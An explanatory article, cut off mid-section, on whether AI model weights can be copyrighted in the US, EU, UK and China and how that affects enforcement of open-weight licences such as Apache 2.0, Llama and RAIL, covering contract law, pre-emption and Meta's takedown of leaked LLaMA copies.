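# Are AI model weights copyrightable, and what follows for the licences attached to them?

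## What model weights are and how a licence controls them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine the model's output for a given input. Many companies and research groups put their models' weights online for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight whatever terms the developer attaches. Some developers reuse an open-source software licence, and others have their lawyers draft a new one that lists forbidden uses. Nearly all of these licences work at least partly as copyright licences, in which a copyright owner permits what would otherwise be infringement. Whether anyone owns a copyright in weights is uncertain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds no settled precedent and considers copyright unlikely because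 the law requires a human author.

### What a weights file contains

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes weights as large arrays of floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually store decimals. A typical file starts with a short index of each array's name and dimensions, followed by the numbers. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes. Someone who opens the file finds no sentences or pictures, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training material.

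Training and running a model also involve training data, training code and inference code, and the law may treat each differently. The training data is the text, images or other material on which the developer trains the model. The training code adjusts the weights. The inference code loads the finished weights and uses them to compute an output from a user's input. People write both kinds of code, and courts accept that copyright covers source code. Copyright is therefore most secure in the code, but it protects a developer less than it might seem to, because the inference code is also the easiest component to replace. Henderson and Lemley point out that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite it without much trouble.

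### How training produces the numbers

*AI from a legal perspective* (Edge, 2023), a report of a conference talk by the open-source lawyer Van Lindberg, describes training as a loop of measuring, predicting, checking and updating. A computer repeats the loop billions of times. The same loop works on a model with a single weight, which is small enough to follow by hand.

Suppose a person wants a formula that fits two points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and picks the form y = wx. Here w is the only weight. The person starts it at w = 0 and needs a measure of error, which practitioners call the loss. Half the mean squared error will do:

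L(w) = ½ × [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] / 2 = 1.25 (w − 2)²

The slope of this curve at any w is 2.5 (w − 2). It shows which way the loss rises, so the procedure moves w the opposite way, by the slope times a step size that the person sets at 0.1.

| w | Predictions for x = 1 and x = 2 | Loss | Slope | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.81 | −3.75 | 0.875 |
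| 0.875 | 0.875 and 1.75 | 1.58 | −2.81 | 1.156 |

Each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 2. After twenty steps w stands at about 1.994.

A person chose the two data points, the formula, the measure of error, the starting value and the step size, and the procedure used them to compute 0.5, 0.875 and every later value. In this toy case, any starting value and any step size between 0 and 0.8 lead to the same answer, 2, because the data and the formula determine it. The starting value and the step size affect only the values computed along the way.

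Many different sets of weights would fit a large network's training data about equally well. The developer starts from random values, and a different random start produces a different file. The developer also makes much bigger choices than in the example. Henderson and Lemley note that selecting and cleaning the training data often takes significant human effort and judgement. But nobody picks the value of any individual weight, or could explain why it is 0.0132 and not 0.0129. The main dispute about copyright in weights is whether choices made before training can make a person the author of the result.

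### Copyright, and why a licence normally works

US copyright protects original works of authorship. A work is original if its author did not copy it and put at least a little creativity into it. Protection covers only the author's expression. Section 102 of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, systems and methods of operation, however original they are. Someone who writes a manual on sharpening knives can stop others from reprinting it, but anyone may use the sharpening method it describes.

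Within those limits, the owner has the exclusive rights to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform it publicly, display it publicly and create derivative works. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, listed these rights in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). It also quoted an earlier case for the feature that matters most here: "A copyright is a right against the world." A stranger who finds a novel on a train and prints a thousand copies infringes the copyright even though he never agreed to anything, whereas a contract generally binds only the people who made it.

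A public licence is possible because copying without permission infringes copyright, so the owner can give permission on terms. A person who downloads a program and ignores the accompanying licence file cannot defend himself by saying that he never accepted the licence, because without it he had no right to copy or distribute the program. This holds whether he got the program from the owner or from someone else. *The Nature of an Intellectual Property License* (Contreras, 2022) discusses the view, taken by some courts, that a licence amounts to a promise by the owner not to sue. On that view, the promise has value only if the owner would otherwise have grounds to sue.

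### Conditions and covenants

Even when a copyright is valid, only some licence terms can be enforced through copyright law. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission a licence grants, from covenants, which are promises made alongside that permission. A licensee who breaks a condition may be copying without permission and therefore infringing. If the licensee breaks a covenant, the permission remains in place and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

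The owner usually much prefers a copyright claim to a contract claim. In a footnote to *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit compared the remedies. Contract damages are generally limited to the actual loss. A copyright owner can recover that loss and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, and can ask for an injunction, seizure of infringing copies and legal fees. Copyright also binds later recipients who have no contract with the owner.

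When an author gives software away, the difference can decide whether they have any remedy. The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned a program for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen ran the project and released the code free of charge under the Artistic License, an open-source licence. He alleged that a company run by Matthew Katzer put parts of the code into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of what it had changed. The trial court saw at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because the licence gave permission to copy, modify and distribute "provided that" the user did certain things, and under California contract law those words normally create a condition. It sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider the injunction. Both sides had admitted at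 the hearing that contract damages might be impossible to calculate, so a contract claim alone could have left Jacobsen with nothing.

The wording of Sun's licence hurt its case against Microsoft over Java, a programming language that Sun designed so that one program would run on any operating system. Microsoft paid $3.75 million a year for the licence and agreed to keep its version compatible. Sun sued, alleging that Microsoft had not, and won an early injunction. The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside in *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (1999) because Sun first had to show that the compatibility terms limited the scope of the licence. Sun failed to show this in *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (2000), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The clauses that granted the licence did not mention compatibility, while a related trademark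 licence between the same parties expressly made permission depend on passing Sun's tests. The judge inferred that the parties knew how to write a condition and had not written one here.

Under *MDY*, a breach of a licence must also be connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights to count as infringement, and careful drafting cannot satisfy that requirement. Blizzard's terms for its online game World of Warcraft forbade bots, programs that play the game for the user. MDY sold one anyway, and had sold about 120,000 licences for it by September 2008. Blizzard argued that a player who used the bot broke the terms of the licence and therefore infringed every time the computer copied the game into its working memory. The Ninth Circuit held that the ban was a covenant, and explained the exclusive-rights requirement with an example from an earlier case, in which a licence allows one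 copy of a book but forbids the licensee to read the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaks a promise, because reading is not among the exclusive rights. The court reasoned that without this limit, a software owner could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

Model developers face the same limit. Running a model also copies it into memory, and most of what developers want to forbid involves running the model.

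### The licences developers use

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 come from open-source software and allow almost any use. Apache 2.0 lets people redistribute the work provided that they pass on a copy of the licence and mark the files they have modified. These duties resemble those in *Jacobsen* in wording and subject. They apply to distribution, which is an exclusive right of the copyright holder, so a court could readily treat them as conditions if there is a copyright.

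Software developers also use copyleft licences, which require modified versions to be distributed under the same licence. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that these licences typically cover code and that there is no consensus on how copyleft terms would apply to weights.

Company licences give broad permission but keep some control. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (April 2025) requires anyone who distributes copies to include an attribution notice. A business whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Users must also follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the agreement incorporates by reference. For models that handle images as well as text, that policy withholds the licence's main rights from individuals domiciled in the European Union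 and companies with their principal place of business there. People who merely use a product built on such a model are exempt. An EU company that copies one of these models does so without a licence, so it infringes Meta's copyright, if Meta has one, rather than breaching licence terms.

RAIL licences, short for Responsible AI Licenses, allow sharing but forbid listed uses. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, follows this pattern. As Henderson and Lemley quote it from August 2024, it forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", or to spread verifiably false information in order to harm people. Under *MDY*, these bans look more like the ban on bots in that case than the duties in *Jacobsen*. Defaming someone does not infringe a copyright owner's exclusive rights, so in the Ninth Circuit a licensor might have only a contract claim even if its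 copyright were certain. A licensor that can terminate the licence of a user in breach can then treat any later copying as infringement, but only if it holds a copyright.

Chae and colleagues counted the types of licence used by the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, as of 11 January 2026. Each model counts once, however many downloads it has, and the figures exclude less popular models. Permissive licences covered 307 models (61.4%), of which 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, including Llama's licence, the RAIL family and the agreement of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Google's Gemma models, which come under Google's own terms and a separate policy on prohibited uses, made up 3.4%.

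The boundary between these groups is not always clear. Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, mostly carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for them, but neither the licences nor the models' documentation pages mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that a permission as broad as Apache's leaves no room for such a policy.

Another 75 models came with no explicit licence, which ordinarily means that only the owner may copy them. If weights carry no copyright, anyone may copy them. The lack of copyright would also threaten every licence in the sample. Jacobsen could enforce his conditions because nobody disputed that he held a copyright in his code, whereas a model's developer may have no copyright to license.

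## The argument that weights are not copyrightable, and the objections

Henderson and Lemley argue that developers probably hold no copyright in their weights under US law. Their argument has four premises:

1. Copyright requires a human author.
2. The training procedure fixes the value of each weight, and no person does.
3. Weights are functional, so section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes them, whoever wrote them.
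4. A copyright in the training set, as a compilation, would not extend to the weights.

The lack of a human author and the functional nature of weights would each be enough to defeat a developer's copyright claim. The developer therefore has to win on both points, or show that the file contains some other work of its own.

Henderson and Lemley hedge throughout. They write that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases", and that the reasoning the US Copyright Office applies to AI outputs "may apply" to weights too. In a later article, *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) disclose that Lemley represented defendants in copyright suits against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. Meta and Stability AI would both gain from owning a copyright in their weights, so his conclusion runs against the interests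 of those former clients.

### Whether anyone is the author

Under guidance it issued in March 2023, the Copyright Office refuses to register anything that a machine produces automatically without creative input from a person. The guidance compares a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare gets a recognisable poem on that subject, but the system determines the rhymes and the words. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. Researchers who want a model to answer from a particular political viewpoint, for instance, collect texts that express it and update the weights until the outputs shift. They control the individual weights no more directly than someone writing a prompt controls the words of a poem.

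The courts have since endorsed the human authorship requirement, in a case that did not test its limits. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his machine as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the author must be a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, but it can still take up the issue, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). According to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Thaler waived the argument that he was the author himself. According to Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, the ruling leaves open the status of works that have a named human author and some human contribution.

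A model developer would name itself as the author, rather than its training software, as the employer of the people who chose the data, the architecture and the method. *Thaler* does not rule out that claim.

The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give users enough control over current systems to make them authors of the output. People can still hold copyright in their own expression if it remains perceptible in the output, and in their creative arrangement or modification of the output. Weights fit this test badly because, although a developer's staff may have written some of the training text, nobody can perceive that text in a table of numbers, except perhaps where the model has memorised it.

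Developers who claim copyright in weights can draw a better analogy with photography. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde against a company that argued a camera merely records what is in front of it. The Court pointed to Sarony's choices of pose, costume and light. Like Sarony, a developer arranges the work beforehand and then lets a machine run.

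Jason Allen is now making this argument about AI images. He used more than 600 prompts to produce a picture with Midjourney, and sued when the Copyright Office refused to register it. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he cites *Burrow-Giles* and compares AI to a camera. He also complains of a double standard, because photographers keep their copyright when chance affects the picture. The government answers that his prompts were only ideas and that Midjourney made the expressive choices. The case was still pending in mid-2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* predicts that the ruling will be the first to directly address how much creative direction copyright requires.

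A win for Allen would help developers, but their position differs from his and from Sarony's. Sarony's choices are visible in the photograph, and Allen could look at each image and prompt again until he liked the result. A developer's choices show in how the model behaves, such as how accurately it answers, rather than in the numbers that make up the weights. Section 102(b) is meant to keep copyright from covering what a thing does. A developer could reply that a model's tone or sense of humour is more than a function, but the expression would still be in the outputs, and the weights would be the means of producing it.

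Henderson and Lemley concede that developers can sometimes make fine-grained edits to particular behaviours, but answer that training still produces most of what a model does. Someone who changed a few hundred weights by hand would have a better claim to authorship of those changes, though they would still have to show that the changes were expression.

### Whether weights are too functional

US courts have long refused to protect the purely functional parts of software. In most of those cases, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge, the defendant copied one functional element, such as an interface, and wrote the rest itself. People who download a model copy the whole file, and copying a whole program is normally infringement even when the program is unreadable to humans.

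The leading case is *Apple Computer v. Franklin Computer* (1983). Franklin had copied Apple's operating system programs so that the computer it sold could run Apple's software. Those programs existed as object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Franklin argued that an operating system is a method of operation. The Third Circuit disagreed, reasoning that Apple claimed only its particular instructions, and that a program counts as expression if other people can write a different one that does the same job. Code can therefore be copyrighted even if it is unreadable or exists purely to make a machine work.

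Henderson and Lemley reply that object code usually derives from something a person wrote. A programmer writes source code in a language such as Python or C, and software called a compiler translates it. Weights have no human-written original. This is a sound point about authorship, but it does not show that weights are any more functional than an operating system. Weights even have a fairly strong case under *Apple*'s test, since many different files would do the same job. The developer's difficulty is that the selection among those files was made by chance, not by a person. Function is therefore the weaker of the two grounds for denying copyright, at least when a developer objects to wholesale copying.

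The reply also depends on people writing the source code, but AI increasingly writes it. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, cites Google's report that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024. He points out that if AI-generated work has no copyright, much of what the software industry produces is in the public domain, though he suspects that existing law may already avoid that result. Guadamuz is writing about AI outputs, not weights, but if courts decide that a programmer who directs a coding agent is the author of its code, developers will ask why directing a training run is different.

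### The training set as a compilation

A developer might concede that the weights have no author and claim copyright in the training set instead. Copyright can protect a creative selection or arrangement of material, even if the compiler owns none of the items. *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) set limits on this protection. One publisher had copied listings from another's telephone directory, and the Supreme Court held that the names and numbers were unprotected facts and that listing them alphabetically involved no creativity. It also held that hard work does not earn a copyright, so the cost of training a model does not strengthen the developer's claim.

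Most training sets start from an existing collection, such as Common Crawl's free archive of web pages, which developers then filter with automated tools. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything available on the internet is a creative selection. Deliberate, individual filtering decisions might qualify, but Henderson and Lemley call any such right "murky at best".

The developer would still have to show that the weights are a derivative work of the training set. A work is a derivative of another only if the two are substantially similar, and an array of decimals looks nothing like a collection of web pages. Training also does not preserve the selection of documents in any orderly way, since one document may strongly influence the weights while another leaves no trace. This problem would remain even for a small training set that the developer's staff wrote, which is the kind most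 likely to have its own copyright.

### Three simple cases

One of the two main objections can apply without the other, as a network small enough to build by hand shows. An artificial neuron can compute the logical operation AND if it has two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. Each input is 0 or 1. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds the threshold. The sum is 0 for two zeros, 1 for a single one and 2 for two ones, so only two ones produce an output of 1. A person chose every number, so the human authorship requirement poses no difficulty. But a copyright claim still fails, because the numbers do nothing except carry out AND. Although the person could have set the threshold at 1.2 or 1.9 instead, the choice expressed nothing, since the neuron would compute AND either way. The existence of alternatives, which is *Apple*'s test,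 is therefore not enough to make something expression.

Whether the average of two models is copyrightable is less clear. If two models have the same architecture, anyone can average each pair of corresponding weights, so that 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.4. Practitioners do this to combine the strengths of both models. The person chooses two models and a formula, and a computer calculates billions of new values. The formula is a method, which copyright does not protect, and two items are about the smallest selection a compilation can have. Someone who tuned a separate mixing ratio for each layer of the network would make more choices, but for the functional purpose of improving performance.

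The third case gives the developer its best chance. Suppose a developer owns the copyright in a poem and trains a model until it reliably reproduces the poem. Anyone who copies the weights then arguably copies the poem too, and needs a licence. Henderson and Lemley call this possibility technically dubious. The copyright would also cover only the poem. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a dispute over public property data inside a copyrighted program, the Seventh Circuit suggested that a user may copy protected material if that is the only way to reach unprotected data. A downloader who wanted only the weights could raise the same defence.

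### Copies of other people's works

Another reason for developers to avoid the poem argument is that copyright owners are making it against them. If a model contains a copy of the developer's poem, it can also contain copies of novels, articles and songs that the developer never licensed. OpenAI told a New York court in 2024 that its models' reproduction of newspaper articles was "highly anomalous", so it would have difficulty arguing in another court that its weights are a store of text.

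Lemley and Cooper consider when a model's weights count as a copy of a work. They report that more than a hundred US lawsuits over generative AI are pending and that US courts have not yet decided this question, although some have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. They expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

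European courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy, because there was no proof that it stored any of Getty's pictures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) lists that ruling as under appeal in February 2026. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) discusses the Munich court's preliminary ruling of 31 July 2026 in another GEMA case, against the music generator Suno.

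None of this gives a developer a copyright. If weights contain a song, the songwriter still owns the song. Under section 103 of the US Copyright Act, someone who uses another person's work unlawfully gets no protection for the parts that use it, so a finding of copying could leave a developer worse off. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the Munich court held OpenAI responsible because it selects the data, trains the model and controls what the model memorises. The court was deciding liability, so its ruling doesn't establish that this kind of control makes a developer an author, as developers argue, since a person who runs a photocopier is responsible for the copies without being the author of anything.

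### A ruling on weights from Beijing

In a Chinese case, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, sued a company called Yiruike, claiming that it had taken the structure and weights of the model behind an effect that turns selfies into manga characters. Douyin launched the effect in June 2020, and Yiruike added a very similar one to its app B612 seven weeks later. *科技法治典型案例集*, an official collection of Beijing cases from 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室, reports that Douyin pleaded both copyright infringement and unfair competition and asked for more than 5 million yuan. The court found the two models highly similar, down to the data in their layers and the flaws in the pictures they produced, and Yiruike could not show that it had developed its own.

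The trial court upheld only the unfair competition claim and awarded 1.5 million yuan plus 100,000 yuan in costs. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court dismissed Yiruike's appeal on 31 March 2025. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) summarises the result as protection under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law but not under copyright law. China's highest court has since listed the decision as a model case, with reasoning based on Douyin's investment and Yiruike's free-riding (China IP Law Update, *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, 2025).

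Artists had drawn the characters in Douyin's training data by hand, so people put more visible creative work into this model than into most. The copyright claim still failed, and the published summaries do not explain why, which limits what courts elsewhere can learn from the case about authorship or function.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU copyright law raises similar doubts. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* concludes that most trained models would lack a valid claim of authorship, and that any protection would cover the model's inner structure but leave its function free to copy. The lawyer Nuno Sousa e Silva, in Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, thinks function is the harder obstacle. He relies on *BSA* (C-393/09), where the EU's Court of Justice held that expression dictated by technical function is not original, and reasons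 that each weight can only take the form of a number. This argument is convincing for a single weight but less so for a whole file, since many different files would work.

Sousa e Silva thinks weights are more likely to be protected by the EU database right, which covers substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. A database must consist of independent items that are arranged methodically and individually accessible. A single weight means little on its own, but the Court of Justice has read the definition broadly and accepted in *Verlag Esterbauer* (C-490/14) that a topographical map can qualify as a database.

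The main obstacle is *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (C-203/02), about a bookmaker that used the racing authority's lists of runners. The Court of Justice held that the investment must go into finding and collecting existing material. Money spent on creating the material does not count, and training appears to create weights. Sousa e Silva responds that weights represent information already in the training data, and that numbers exist before anyone collects them. The argument about numbers is too broad, because the horses' names also existed before the racing authority listed them. He also suggests that training is an investment in presenting the data, because it gives the data a new structure. This argument is stronger, but it relies on a very broad reading of "presenting".

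If the argument succeeded, the right would last 15 years, and a substantial new investment could renew it. It would also apply to people who fine-tune a model and redistribute it, so licensors could enforce their terms without relying on a contract. But only people and companies based in the EU qualify, so Mistral, a French developer, could claim the right, while Meta, a US company, could not.

UK law comes closer to solving the authorship problem. When a computer generates a work without a human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. A company that assembles the data, pays for the computers and starts the training run fits that description well. The company would still have to show that the weights are original and that they are a literary work, a category that includes computer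 programs and tables. English courts now assess originality by asking whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, a test that is hard to apply to a work with no human author. In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation that asked, among other things, whether to abolish the protection for computer-generated works.

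## Whether contract or trade secret law can replace copyright

A developer without copyright in its weights can still require people to agree to a contract before downloading them. The contract binds the people who agree, but generally not anyone who gets the weights from them.

Suppose company A puts weights online under a licence that forbids using them "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", a restriction that Henderson and Lemley quote from a 2022 RAIL licence. The licence also requires anyone who shares the weights to include its terms. B clicks "agree" on A's website, downloads the weights and posts them on a mirror site without the terms. C downloads them from the mirror and sells a chatbot that uses them to give medical advice.

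| What happened | A's claim if it owns a copyright | A's claim if it owns none |
|---|---|---|
| B posts the weights without the terms | Infringement, if the duty to include the terms is a condition; also breach of contract | Breach of contract |
| C copies the weights | Infringement, unless C accepts A's licence | None |
| C gives medical advice | Breach of contract, if C accepted A's licence | None |

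If A owns a copyright, C must either accept A's licence or infringe. Otherwise, C needs no permission and has promised nothing. A could try to sue C for interfering with A's contract with B, but that claim requires C to have known about the contract, and the mirror shows no terms.

Courts have sometimes enforced terms that are passed on with software and appear on each new user's screen, but a weights file cannot display anything by itself. Henderson and Lemley also point out that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, so C's situation is common.

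### When online terms form a contract

US courts generally ask whether a user had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. B's click satisfies both requirements. Meta and Stability AI require a similar click before people can download Llama or Stable Diffusion from their official pages.

Courts are more sceptical of "browsewrap", where a website links to its terms and treats any use of the site as acceptance. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to terms linked at the bottom of the page. The link was close to the buttons he had to click, but nothing prompted him to read or agree to the terms. Many model developers give even less notice. Chae and colleagues found that only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face mentioned a use policy in their documentation.

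Open-source licences usually don't require users to agree to them, because a copyright owner can grant permission without agreement. If model weights aren't copyrightable, a developer who released them under such a licence may have no contract either.

Even when A has a valid contract with B, it may not get a useful remedy. Contract damages generally compensate for actual loss, and A may have little to claim because it gave the weights away. In a 2024 case about scraping, the automated copying of web pages, a California federal judge refused to let a contract claim proceed without a showing of harm. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* quotes his statement of California law: "[a] breach of contract without damage is not actionable."

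A could instead ask a court to order B to keep its promise. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) describes an attempt to enforce a software licence this way. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio under the GPL, a copyleft licence, and asked for the source code rather than money. Meeker calls such orders rare in contract law and nearly unheard of in copyright law. Vizio failed to move the case to federal court as a copyright dispute, and in May 2024 the case was awaiting trial in state court. A similar order could make B take down its mirror, but C would still have its copy.

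### When copyright law displaces a contract

B could also argue that section 301 of the Copyright Act pre-empts the claim. That section pre-empts state-law claims, including some contract claims, if the material falls within the general subject matter of copyright and the claim asserts a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

Material can fall within that subject matter without being protected, as facts in a book do. Congress left those facts free for anyone to copy, and a state would undo that choice if it let a publisher forbid the copying by other means. The Sixth Circuit has therefore described the "shadow" of pre-emption as broader than the "wing" of copyright protection. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to treat AI models the same way, though they know of no case on whether a machine-produced literary work falls within the scope of pre-emption.

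A developer could dispute this step. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that a claim over ideas was not pre-empted because ideas lie outside the subject matter of copyright. If weights are only a procedure, as argued under section 102(b), the same reasoning could save a contract about them from pre-emption. Henderson and Lemley think *Dunlap* conflicts with the statute and hope that courts will ignore the decision.

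Courts decide whether the claimed right is equivalent to copyright by looking for an "extra element". If the plaintiff, like a copyright owner, need only prove that the defendant copied, distributed or displayed the material, federal law displaces the state claim. If the plaintiff must also prove something that makes the claim qualitatively different, such as a breach of confidence, the claim survives. The appeals courts disagree about whether a promise counts as such an element.

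In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that it generally is. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a database of telephone listings on disc and sold access to it online, although the licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings and still enforced the licence. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a contract affects only its parties, whereas copyright restricts everyone. He observed that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street. This reasoning supports A's contract claim against B and explains why A has none against C.

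The Second Circuit took a narrower view of contracts in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions into search results in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the songwriters' representatives for the right to display them. The court held that federal law displaced the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction and derivative use, which copyright already governs. The Supreme Court declined to hear Genius's appeal in 2023. Many courts still follow *ProCD*, but the Second and Sixth Circuits do not, and Henderson and Lemley consider the Ninth Circuit's position uncertain.

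A contract that passes the extra-element test can still fail if enforcing it would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act. Lawyers call this conflict pre-emption. Judge William Alsup relied on it in May 2024 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, the scraping case in which he also found no showing of harm. X, formerly Twitter, had sued a company that copied public posts and sold them. Alsup gave three reasons for rejecting the claims over copying and selling:

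- X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet it wanted to exclude others as if it owned them.
- X's terms would have prevented anyone from relying on fair use, which allows some copying without permission.
- X was trying to control material that copyright leaves free, such as user names and counts of likes.

Alsup distinguished X's terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. X imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, so the terms worked much like a private copyright law. The law firm Skadden (2024) called the decision arguably a significant departure from years of cases about the extra element. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, praised Alsup's approach but acknowledged that very few courts had used it for contracts.

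Another judge in the same district has since ruled in favour of contract claims. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' posts to train its Claude models. Anthropic had the case moved to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were copyright claims in disguise. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) explains that she found an extra element in every claim, including the breach of Reddit's ban on commercial scraping. Her ruling decided only which court would hear the case, but it is still an encouraging precedent for A, because a licence can also restrict what people do with material after they copy it.

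Contracts can restrict more under European law. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive does not stop a company from using a contract to restrict the use of an unprotected database. An EU developer whose weights qualify for neither copyright nor the database right could therefore hold B to its terms, subject to ordinary contract law.

### Which restrictions are most likely to survive

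Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are the most vulnerable licence terms. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama". A ban on training from outputs closely resembles Genius's attempt to control copies of lyrics it did not own. Each of Alsup's objections also applies to such a ban, especially when the company imposing it relies on fair use to train on other people's work.

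Competition law is a further obstacle, because courts are wary of companies that offer access only to customers who promise not to compete. A developer that instead sued for copyright infringement could face the defence of copyright misuse. The Fourth Circuit applied that defence in *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990) to a software licence that barred competition for 99 years.

Limits on commercial use have a better chance of surviving pre-emption, since the licence the Seventh Circuit enforced in *ProCD* contained one. Even courts that readily find pre-emption have enforced promises to pay for material, and a non-commercial licence can look like a way to reserve paid use. But a ban on commercial use is not a promise to pay, and the developer could have charged a fee instead. Alsup counted X's wish to be paid against the company. In the Second Circuit, a non-commercial limit that amounted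 to a ban on copying would probably fail.

Responsible-use restrictions have the best prospects. Meta's Llama 4 policy prohibits "Impersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right". To prove a breach, Meta would have to show deception and a lack of consent, neither of which is part of a copyright claim. Alsup himself said that state privacy laws should survive because they protect something other than copyright. A's ban on medical advice also concerns safety rather than copying, and it is specific enough for a court to apply.

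It would be harder to defend as policy. Henderson and Lemley argue that blanket bans on using AI for medical diagnosis may do harm if they become common. They also found that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice, although the developers' policies restricted such advice. B could point out that A's model readily does what A's licence forbids.

Developers have little financial reason to sue over the restrictions most likely to survive pre-emption. If B breaches one by giving bad medical advice, its patients suffer the harm, and A may have no loss to claim. A competitor trained on A's model could cost A a great deal of money, but the ban on building one is the term most likely to be pre-empted.

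### What developers have done to enforce their terms

Meta tried to use copyright to contain the first LLaMA model. On 24 February 2023 it offered the weights to approved researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package a week later, and copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face. On 20 March a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice for a repository called llama-dl. It used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects websites from liability if they remove infringing material on request. According to GitHub's published copy of the notice (Meta, 2023), GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories because Meta's agent alleged that most of the copies infringed too.

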